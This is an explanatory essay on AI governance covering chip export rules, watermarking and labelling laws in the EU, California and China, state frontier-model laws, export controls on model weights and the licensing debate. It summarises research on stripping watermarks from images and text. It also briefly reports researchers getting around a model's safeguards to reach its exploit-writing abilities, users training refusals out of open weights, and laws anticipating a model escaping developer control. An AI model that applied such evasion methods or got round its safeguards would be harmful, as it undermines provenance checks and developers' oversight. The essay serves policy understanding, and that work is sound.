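Rules on individual chips are a closer precedent. In 2023 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted data-centre chips and some others with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more. The RTX 4090 scores about 5,300, so Nvidia released a slightly slower version for Chinese gamers. Owners elsewhere could keep using the original because the rule governed exports to certain countries, not ownership.

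The House committee's version of the Chip Security Act would likewise cover only chips that companies send to foreign countries or transfer within them. An American who bought a card in a shop would have no legal duty to let anyone check its location. But a manufacturer may find it cheaper to put the same software in every chip, just as some Wi-Fi router makers locked all their firmware to comply with a rule about radio settings. Congress could prevent this by limiting the requirement to data-centre chips and letting domestic buyers remove the software.

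People who rent computing power are more likely to notice the controls. To know whether it serves Chinese companies, a cloud company has to ask its customers who they are and who owns them. A student who rents a few chips for an afternoon is far below the threshold, but may still have to prove their identity because the cloud company doesn't want to lose its chip supply.

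## Required marks on AI-generated content

Few companies can afford to train a leading AI model, but anyone with a phone can use one to fake a photograph. Some governments therefore also regulate what AI systems produce. China has required companies to mark AI-generated content since September 2025, and the European Union and California have done so since August 2026.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026) describes the harms that worried legislators. Scammers took $25.6 million from a company in Hong Kong by staging a video call in which every participant except the victim was fake. Schoolboys have used apps to turn photographs of classmates into nude pictures. A mark does not stop anyone from making a fake, but it may warn the people who see it. Companies mark content by attaching a signed record to the file or hiding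 a watermark in the content.

### Signed records

Provenance data is information about where a piece of content came from and how people have changed it. Software often stores it as metadata, the descriptive information that travels inside a file, such as the time of a photograph. Because anyone can edit ordinary metadata, companies sign it. C2PA, the main industry standard, works roughly as follows when somebody asks an image generator for a picture of a flooded street:

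1. The generator calculates a hash of the picture.
2. It writes a record containing the hash, the generator's name and the time.
3. It signs the record with the company's secret key and stores it in the file.
4. A newspaper's picture editor opens the file, and the editor's software recalculates the hash and checks the signature with the company's public key.

The hashes will not match if somebody has altered the picture, and the signature will fail if somebody has altered the record. But TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* points out that signing reveals tampering without preventing someone from removing the record. For example, a screenshot of the flooded street is a new file with no record.

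### Watermarks in pictures and sound

A watermark is part of the picture, so it survives a screenshot if the pattern is strong enough. A simple version works on a grey photograph of a million pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 255. A secret key selects 100,000 pairs of pixels, and the software makes the first pixel in each pair one step brighter and the second one step darker, which is too small a change for anyone to see.

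The detector uses the same key to find the pairs, subtracts the second pixel's brightness from the first's, and adds up the results. In an unmarked photograph the differences mostly cancel out, and the total usually falls within 100,000 of zero. The watermark adds 2 per pair, or 200,000 altogether, so a total near 200,000 is fairly strong evidence that the photograph is marked.

Cropping the photograph would defeat this simple version, because the key would select the wrong pixels. Newer systems, such as Google's SynthID, use neural networks that learn to hide patterns and find them even after changes like cropping. Sound watermarks change a recording by amounts too small to hear.

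### Watermarks in text

Text has no pixels to adjust, so a watermark has to influence the choice of words. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a widely studied method. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each token, the software uses a secret key and the previous token to divide the vocabulary at random into a green half and a red half, then slightly raises the score of every green token.

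Suppose the model has written "The soup was" and assigns "hot" and "warm" equal probability. If only "warm" is green and the software adds 2 to its score, its odds rise by a factor of about 7.4, which raises its probability from 50 to 88 percent. If only one word makes sense, the model will almost always produce it whatever its colour. Computer code and lists of facts often leave only one sensible word, so they carry a weaker watermark than stories.

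The detector needs the key but not the model. It counts the green tokens and compares the total with the half that chance would produce. For a text of *T* tokens, of which *G* are green, the score is

*z* = (*G* − *T*/2) / √(*T*/4)

| Text | Tokens | Green | Score | How often unmarked text would score as high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked | 200 | 140 | 5.7 | Less than once in 100 million |
| The same text after somebody rewrites half of it | 200 | 120 | 2.8 | About once in 350 |
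| Marked but short | 20 | 14 | 1.8 | About once in 17 |

A teacher would have to accept a score of 2.8 as proof to catch the rewritten text. At that threshold, the detector would also wrongly flag nearly 3,000 of every million people who wrote their own work.

### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that supply AI systems to mark generated images, audio, video and text in a form that software can detect. Organisations that use AI must disclose when they publish a deepfake, meaning realistic fake content that resembles real people, places or events. They must also disclose AI-generated text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it.

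The rules took effect on 2 August 2026, according to *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), an alert by the law firm Goodwin. A 2026 amendment gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December to add the machine-readable marks, so the duty is very new for most popular systems. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The Act leaves the choice of method to companies. The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) normally requires signatories to use both a signed record in the metadata and a hidden watermark, because neither is reliable enough alone. Plain text cannot carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and very short text needs no mark. The code requires the watermark in text of more than 200 tokens, or about 150 English words. Companies may restrict the text detector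 to verified experts because its results can be less reliable.

About 190 organisations had signed the code by the end of July, according to the European Commission's *Strong backing for the Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the part for providers. The Commission's list for that part does not include Midjourney or xAI, which offer popular image generators. They must still obey Article 50 and show in some other way that their marks are good enough.

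### California's AI Transparency Act

California requires a hidden mark in images, video and audio, but not in text. The current rules date from 30 September 2026, when the governor signed SB 1000 (CalMatters, *SB 1000*, 2026). The mark must include the company's name, the system's name and version, the time and date, a unique identifier, and whether the system created or altered the content. It must also be "extraordinarily difficult to remove", as far as technically feasible.

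Each company must offer a free tool that lets anyone upload content and check it for the company's mark, or direct people to somebody else's tool. The law originally covered only systems with more than a million monthly users. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains that the law now covers any system open to the public in the state. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation.

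Lawmakers dropped an earlier requirement to offer users a visible label. The bill's author argued that visible labels lead people to assume everything unlabelled is genuine. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, a campaign group, objected that a visible label is the easiest way for ordinary people to learn where content came from. Both points are reasonable, but a hidden mark helps only viewers whose software checks for it.

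An amendment reproduced with the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) requires social networks, search engines and similar platforms with more than 2 million monthly users to detect standard provenance data from January 2027. The platforms must show users what the data contains and may not knowingly remove it.

The rules extend to makers of cameras, phones and voice recorders in January 2028. Their new models must have a setting, on by default, that records the manufacturer, the device's name and version, and the date and time. The committee's analysis describes the whole plan as labelling AI content "fake", labelling much real content "real", and showing both labels online.

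### China's labelling rules

China requires both visible and hidden labels. Inside Privacy's *China Releases New Labeling Requirements for AI-Generated Content* (2025) reports that the rules came with a mandatory national standard. A visible label might be the letters "AI" in the corner of a picture, a spoken notice or a particular rhythm in a recording. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) requires companies to add the hidden label to each file as metadata, including the provider's name or code and a number for the content.

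Platforms must check uploads for the metadata and warn viewers when they find it. They must also warn that a post may be AI-generated if the user has declared it so or if it shows other signs of AI. Users must declare any AI content they post, as Loeb & Loeb's *China's AI Labeling Measures and Mandatory National Standards Take Effect September 1* (2025) explains. The rules also forbid maliciously removing or forging labels, or supplying tools for doing so.

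Companies including DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and the video platform Douyin introduced labels or detection tools, according to Caixin Global's *China Enforces AI Content Labeling Rules to Curb Misuse* (2025).

| | European Union | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Images, audio, video, text | Images, audio, video | Images, audio, video, text |
| What the mark contains | That AI made or altered the content | Company, system, time, unique identifier, whether AI created or altered it | That AI made it, the provider, a content number |
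| Who can read it | Anyone with the provider's detector, which may be restricted for text | Anyone, with a free tool | Everyone for visible labels, and software for metadata |
| Main exemptions | Standard editing help, and some law-enforcement uses | Text, minor edits, video games without user-made content, and assistive technology until 2029 | Services not offered to the public in China |

### How well the marks survive

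Screenshots reliably remove metadata, but engineers design the better watermarks to survive them. The committee's analysis is therefore too broad in stating that screenshots, compression and ordinary image editors can remove watermarks relatively easily. Deliberate attacks are a more serious problem for watermarks.

In *UnMarker* (2025), Kassis and Hengartner of the University of Waterloo reasoned that a watermark can survive ordinary editing only if it changes the strength of an image's frequencies, the coarse and fine patterns that make it up. Their program disturbs those frequencies without needing the watermark's secret key or access to its detector. They tested it on seven watermarking methods, and even the most resistant watermark was detectable in only 43 percent of images afterwards.

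Shamshad and colleagues (2025) won a competition to erase hidden watermarks from images. Their method removed 95.7 percent of the watermarks and barely affected picture quality. *SoK: How Robust is Audio Watermarking in Generative AI models?* (2025) tested nine audio watermarks against 109 attack variations, and none withstood them all. One person can publish such an attack as a tool for everyone else, as with Nvidia's gaming cards.

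Text watermarks weaken gradually as people paraphrase the text. In *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023), Kirchenbauer and colleagues found that after human paraphrasing, the detector needed about 800 tokens on average to find the watermark, with a threshold that would wrongly flag one human-written text in 100,000. An essay can be long enough for this, but a typical social media post is too short.

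People can also add an AI mark to genuine content. The committee describes feeding a real photograph into an AI system that returns it unchanged except for a watermark. A politician embarrassed by the photograph could then point to the watermark as evidence that it is fake. The signatures that some cameras add to show that a picture is genuine can be misapplied too. In September 2025 Nikon revoked the signing certificates for one of its cameras after a photographer found a way to make it sign a picture it had not taken.

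### What the compliance surveys found

Before the European and Californian rules took effect, *Missing the Mark* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) examined 50 widely used image generators and found that only 38 percent had adequate machine-readable marks.

Platforms did little better at using the marks that existed. In 2025 the publication Indicator published 516 AI-generated posts on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms correctly labelled about 30 percent of them. That October, the *Washington Post* uploaded an AI-generated video with a signed record to eight platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real, and it put the notice in the description.

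These surveys mostly measured voluntary practice, so they do not show how companies respond to a legal duty. They do suggest that California's rule for platforms may matter as much as its rule for AI companies, because a signed record is of little use to viewers if the platform deletes it during upload.

### How the marks differ from printer dots

Printer manufacturers kept their yellow dots secret. Legislators debated and published the rules for AI marks, and California requires a public tool that reads the marks. Text watermarks are more like the dots, because the company keeps the key and can decide who uses the detector.

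A printer's tracking dots identify one machine. The European rules require only a sign that AI made the content. California's law requires the mark to name the AI system, which millions of people may share, and to include a unique identifier, but it does not specify what the identifier should refer to. If a company gives every picture its own number and stores it with the user's account, it can work out who made the picture. This could be easier than tracing a printer, because one company would hold both the number and the user's details.

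A forger could avoid a color laser printer's tracking dots by buying an inkjet printer, but an AI user may be able to avoid marks without buying anything. The downloadable image generator Stable Diffusion originally came with a watermark that users could turn off by deleting one line of code. From January 2027, California will forbid websites to knowingly offer downloads of AI systems that do not add the marks it requires, but the ban will not affect copies that people already have. Like the old requirement that every pamphlet carry its printer's name, the marks mainly identify the work of people who are not trying to hide.

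### Privacy and its safeguards

Metadata can reveal who made a file and exactly where. This matters most for cameras, because somebody who films police violence may need to publish the video anonymously. The data that California requires cameras to include does not contain the owner's name, the location or a serial number. But if every camera signs its files with its own key, the signature works like a serial number. Manufacturers could reduce the risk by giving many cameras the same key.

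California's law contains safeguards against function creep. The checking tool may display personal information only if the person concerned has agreed, after a warning that it cannot be withdrawn from copies already in circulation. Companies may not keep or sell personal information from people who use the tool, beyond what the law strictly requires. Without this rule, a company could learn which journalists were investigating which pictures. The safeguards still allow companies to keep ordinary account records, which a court could order them to hand over.

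The European code encourages companies to keep private information out of the marks, and to store separately any that a user wants to add. PLMJ, a Portuguese law firm, notes that the code also allows companies to log what their systems produce as an extra way to recognise it. A log of generated text could reveal far more about a user than a watermark does.

China's system gives users less protection. A user can ask for content without a visible label, but the company must then keep a record of the request for at least six months. Other Chinese rules require these services to verify users' real identities. The metadata does not have to name the user, but the authorities could identify them from the content number and the company's records.

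Marks can also reveal private information about people who aren't deceiving anyone. Disability Rights California, an advocacy group, pointed out that people with conditions such as motor neurone disease use AI voices in place of their own. A mark would classify their speech as synthetic and might reveal their disability. Lawmakers exempted such systems until 2029 and set a $50,000 penalty for companies that falsely claim the exemption. Once the exemption ends, the mark must indicate whether the system is mainly assistive technology, which could also reveal a user's disability.

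## Rules on who may build and publish AI models

Marks on AI-generated content matter only when somebody shows the content to other people, so they don't address a user who privately asks a model for help breaking into a computer network. Some governments therefore regulate developers or control who can get a model. Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests, much as manufacturers build copiers that won't copy banknotes.

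### What large developers must publish and report

Three American states have passed laws on "frontier" models, the most capable ones of the day. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow the same core template. The laws identify a frontier model by the amount of computation used to train it. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, which would take 10,000 H100 chips running at full speed about four months.

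SB 53 places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework that explains how it tests whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, how it reduces that risk, and how it protects unreleased weights from theft. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model that helps someone make a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's control.

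When the company releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and warn a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. It must also send the office regular summaries of the risks from models it uses only internally.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
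|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | From 2028 |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Official approval before release | No | No | No |

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's law, the RAISE Act, in March 2026. It gives a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services the power to write further rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* finds that the law's requirements for frameworks and transparency reports are identical to California's. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, faster than California requires.

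Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires an audit (Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). California considered audits, and a "kill switch" for some models, before it settled on a narrower law (Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*). The Illinois auditors will check whether the developer complied with the law, but they will not decide whether a model is safe enough to release.

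### Why a register is not a licence

No official in the three states can stop the release of a model by withholding approval, as an English licenser could with a book. A developer in California can release a model that its own tests found dangerous, as long as it describes the results honestly and follows its framework. The company writes the framework itself, so it can choose to commit to little.

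New York has opened registration for large developers, as The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports. Officials can use a register to find out whom to contact, as they could with Britain's 1799 register of printing presses. Registration would become licensing if officials could refuse or cancel it, and if developing a model without it were illegal.

The computing threshold may also miss dangerous models trained with less computing power, particularly as training methods improve. The California Legislature acknowledged this in SB 53, warning that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

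The federal government has so far preferred voluntary arrangements. An executive order of 2 June 2026 created a framework for developers to work with agencies on security assessments and explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing before release, according to Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*. Some senators want to go further with a bill, drafted in September, that would let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

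China has something close to a licence for chatbots. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) require a security assessment and a filing for services open to the public that could influence opinion, and in practice a company waits for the regulator to accept the filing before it launches. In one of the tests, described in a 2024 technical standard, the company asks the model at least 500 questions it should refuse and at least 500 it should answer. The model passes if it refuses at least 95 percent of the first group and no more than 5 percent of the second. The measures also require the output to reflect "core socialist values", so the same procedure covers both dangerous instructions and political opinions.

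### Export control of weights and models

The first American control on model weights was part of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. It required a licence to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, whose developers had not published the weights. It left out open-weight models, because a licence cannot keep weights in the country once anyone can download them. It also left out closed models weaker than the best open one. The Trump administration shelved the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of it, and later largely repealed it.

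Meanwhile, the Commerce Department tried a more drastic control. On 12 June 2026 it ordered Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to its Mythos and Fable models, even inside the United States. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that researchers had reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards, which gave users full access to the models' ability to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them.

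Anthropic could not tell foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for everyone (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). On 26 June the Commerce Department exempted a list of organisations from the licence requirement for Mythos 5 (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). Meanwhile, OpenAI agreed to let the administration screen users of its own new model (Ruwitch and Simon, *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model*, 2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick later withdrew the requirement for both Anthropic models, citing a new evaluation of the risk that they would reach the wrong hands (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

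Mills calls the June order the first use of American export controls on model weights. The Diffusion Rule came earlier, but nobody enforced it. According to Mayer Brown, the order was new mainly because it treated the model itself as controlled technology and remote access to it as an export. This differed from the department's earlier advice on remote computing, and Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts" (EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026)).

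The State Department's 2013 letter about the Liberator pistol used the same legal idea, but copies of the gun's design files were already circulating by then. Anthropic's models stopped working for everyone because the company had never let anyone download them. The order therefore mainly harmed lawful customers, including Americans, whom an export rule isn't supposed to restrict.

China published its own draft controls on 16 October 2026. The draft would add 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to a catalogue of export restrictions, according to the state-run Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). It would ban exports of core technology from large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence or critical infrastructure. It would also ban exports of tools that generate malicious code and restrict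 exports of tools that find software vulnerabilities, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026).

The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Companies that want to publish more models would get a simplified licence. By 22 October, DeepSeek and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, had already registered to release models openly and license them abroad, according to a state-affiliated account quoted in *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). The account said foreigners could keep using Chinese models through websites and apps. China would therefore control the transfer of a model but not access to it, while the June order to Anthropic controlled both.

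The exemption reflects the fact that no government can recall a published file. It also gives developers a reason to publish early, because the final list may not cover anything released before it takes effect. To limit this, the authorities require companies to register exports of the listed technologies until then, as ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains.

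### Refusing a request and not knowing the answer

The June order followed reports that people could get past the safeguards on Anthropic's models. But the company had kept the weights, so it could still repair the safeguards or switch the models off.

A developer that publishes its weights can do neither, and users can train the model's refusals away. Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it.

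The Chinese company Moonshot tried to reduce the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that Moonshot removed cyberattack material from training, and that the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 percent to 81 percent. This doubled the share of tasks it failed, but it still scored far higher than Moonshot's previous model, which got 33 percent. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November.

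The small effect is not surprising, because hacking depends heavily on general skill in reading and writing code, and removing that skill would ruin the model for ordinary programmers. Filtering should work better when the danger lies in specialised facts. In *Deep Ignorance*, Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues (2025) removed material related to biological weapons from the training data of small models. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, and the filter did not measurably harm their other abilities. But they could still use dangerous information when a user or a search tool supplied it.

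Filtering knowledge of cyberattacks out of a model's training data also makes the model less useful to security staff, who use that knowledge to test their networks before criminals do. Owners can't easily restore what was filtered out, which makes filtering safer than training the model to refuse, but also harder on people with a lawful reason to want the knowledge.

### The argument over licences

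Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate committee in May 2023 that a new agency should license the most capable models and be able to revoke those licences. Markus Anderljung, Joslyn Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, considered licences as one way to enforce safety standards. They argued that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse after release, and that models spread quickly. Reporting laws mostly work after something has gone wrong, and a published model cannot be withdrawn. Supporters of licensing add that governments already inspect nuclear plants and airliners before accidents happen.

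Opponents compare a licence to build AI with a licence to print. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, warned in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that licensing would concentrate power in a few companies and governments, and could reverse gains that followed the spread of knowledge in the Enlightenment. The Stationers' Company shows how established firms can use a government's fears against their competitors. OpenAI could easily afford a licence that costs millions of dollars, but a university might not be able to.

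The companies' behaviour only partly supports this suspicion. By May 2025 Altman was telling senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". A company confident that licences would protect it from competition would have had less reason to change its position.

If a licence requires the developer to monitor users and withdraw a faulty model, no open-weight model can qualify, so the licence in effect bans publishing weights. Hospitals and researchers that want to run models themselves would then depend on a few companies. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) argued that the right measure is marginal risk, the harm an open model makes possible beyond what people could already do with other tools. The paper found too little research to estimate this risk for most kinds of misuse. Models have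 improved a lot since then, and a downloadable model that passes 81 percent of a hacking test makes it harder to assume that the marginal risk is low.

Several scholars have examined how well older licensing systems fit AI. Daniel Carpenter, who has written a history of American drug regulation, and Carson Ezell studied approval before sale in *Pitfalls and Plausibility of Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They found a weak fit in several respects:

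- Regulators can define a drug by its formula, but a model changes whenever somebody trains it further or connects it to new tools.
- Nobody can yet list the possible harms of a frontier model, let alone attach probabilities to them.
- A patient's side effects stay with the patient, while harm from a model can spread to people who never used it.
- The developer, the companies that adapt the model and the users all affect the outcome, so it is unclear who should run the tests.

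Carpenter and Ezell did not reject approval altogether. They suggested that governments could learn from lighter regulation while testing methods improve, and the state reporting laws could serve this purpose.

Neel Guha, Christie Lawrence and colleagues (2024) were similarly cautious in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, which assessed disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. All four lack agreed technical standards. The problem is worst for licensing, because officials need a test that separates safe models from unsafe ones to decide whether to grant a license.

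Whether nuclear power is a useful precedent depends on whether a government wants to control the training of AI models or their publication. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Michael Vermeer, RAND, 2024) compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and stresses the difference between governing physical materials and governing software. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, so a licence to train resembles a licence to run a reactor. Publishing the model's weights takes an internet connection, so a licence to publish has more in common with the encryption rules of the 1990s.

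*Occupational Licensing*, a White House report from 2015, reviewed research on American trades and professions and found that stricter licensing raised prices by 3 to 16 percent, while most studies found no improvement in quality or safety. Those studies covered jobs where mistakes harm a few customers at a time, so they provide little evidence on whether a licence could prevent a rare disaster.

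The comparison with the English press is stronger on competition than on censorship. American proposals would test what a model can do, such as whether it can help someone make a weapon. Unlike the Licensing Act, they would not limit the number of producers or judge opinions. But a regulator that examines a model's answers could later examine their politics, and China's filing system already examines both. A law that limited the tests to named dangers and let developers appeal to a court would reduce this risk but not remove it.

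### How model weights compare with gun files

Once published, model weights are as hard to recall as files for 3D-printed guns, and in both cases the law is easier to enforce against the publisher than against the people who hold copies. An American state would also struggle to enforce its rules against a foreign publisher such as Moonshot.

Publishers of source code or model weights can claim that a restriction violates their freedom of speech. The claim looks weaker for weights, because courts that protected source code relied on the fact that programmers read it, and nobody can read billions of numbers and learn an idea from them. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein made this argument in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024). Under the Third Circuit's test for gun files, a publisher would have to show that a particular release communicates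 something. A researcher who publishes weights so that colleagues can examine how a model works might be able to show this, but a company that publishes them so that customers can run a chatbot probably could not.

The practical differences are larger. A gun file is a few megabytes, which a home connection of 100 megabits per second can download in less than a second. DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion weights and takes up roughly 700 gigabytes, which would take about 15 hours to download on the same connection. At full size it does not fit in the combined memory of eight H100s, which would cost about $320,000. A gun file needs only a cheap printer, but most people who want to run R1 have to rent the hardware, which makes the cloud company a possible gatekeeper in Kraakman's sense.

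A large model's size limits who can run it, but that doesn't protect anyone from smaller models. Developers publish versions that run on a laptop, and engineers keep finding ways to compress large models. As small models improve, abilities that now require a rack of expensive chips will reach ordinary computers, where people can copy and use model weights much as they do files for 3D-printed guns.

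Weights also go out of date faster than gun designs. A design for a working pistol is about as useful ten years later, but Moonshot's new model scored 81 percent on a test where its predecessor scored 33. Delaying the publication of a gun file therefore achieves little, but a six-month delay in releasing a model's weights could give software companies time to find and fix the flaws the model would have exposed. The delay helps only if no other developer publishes an equally capable model in the meantime.
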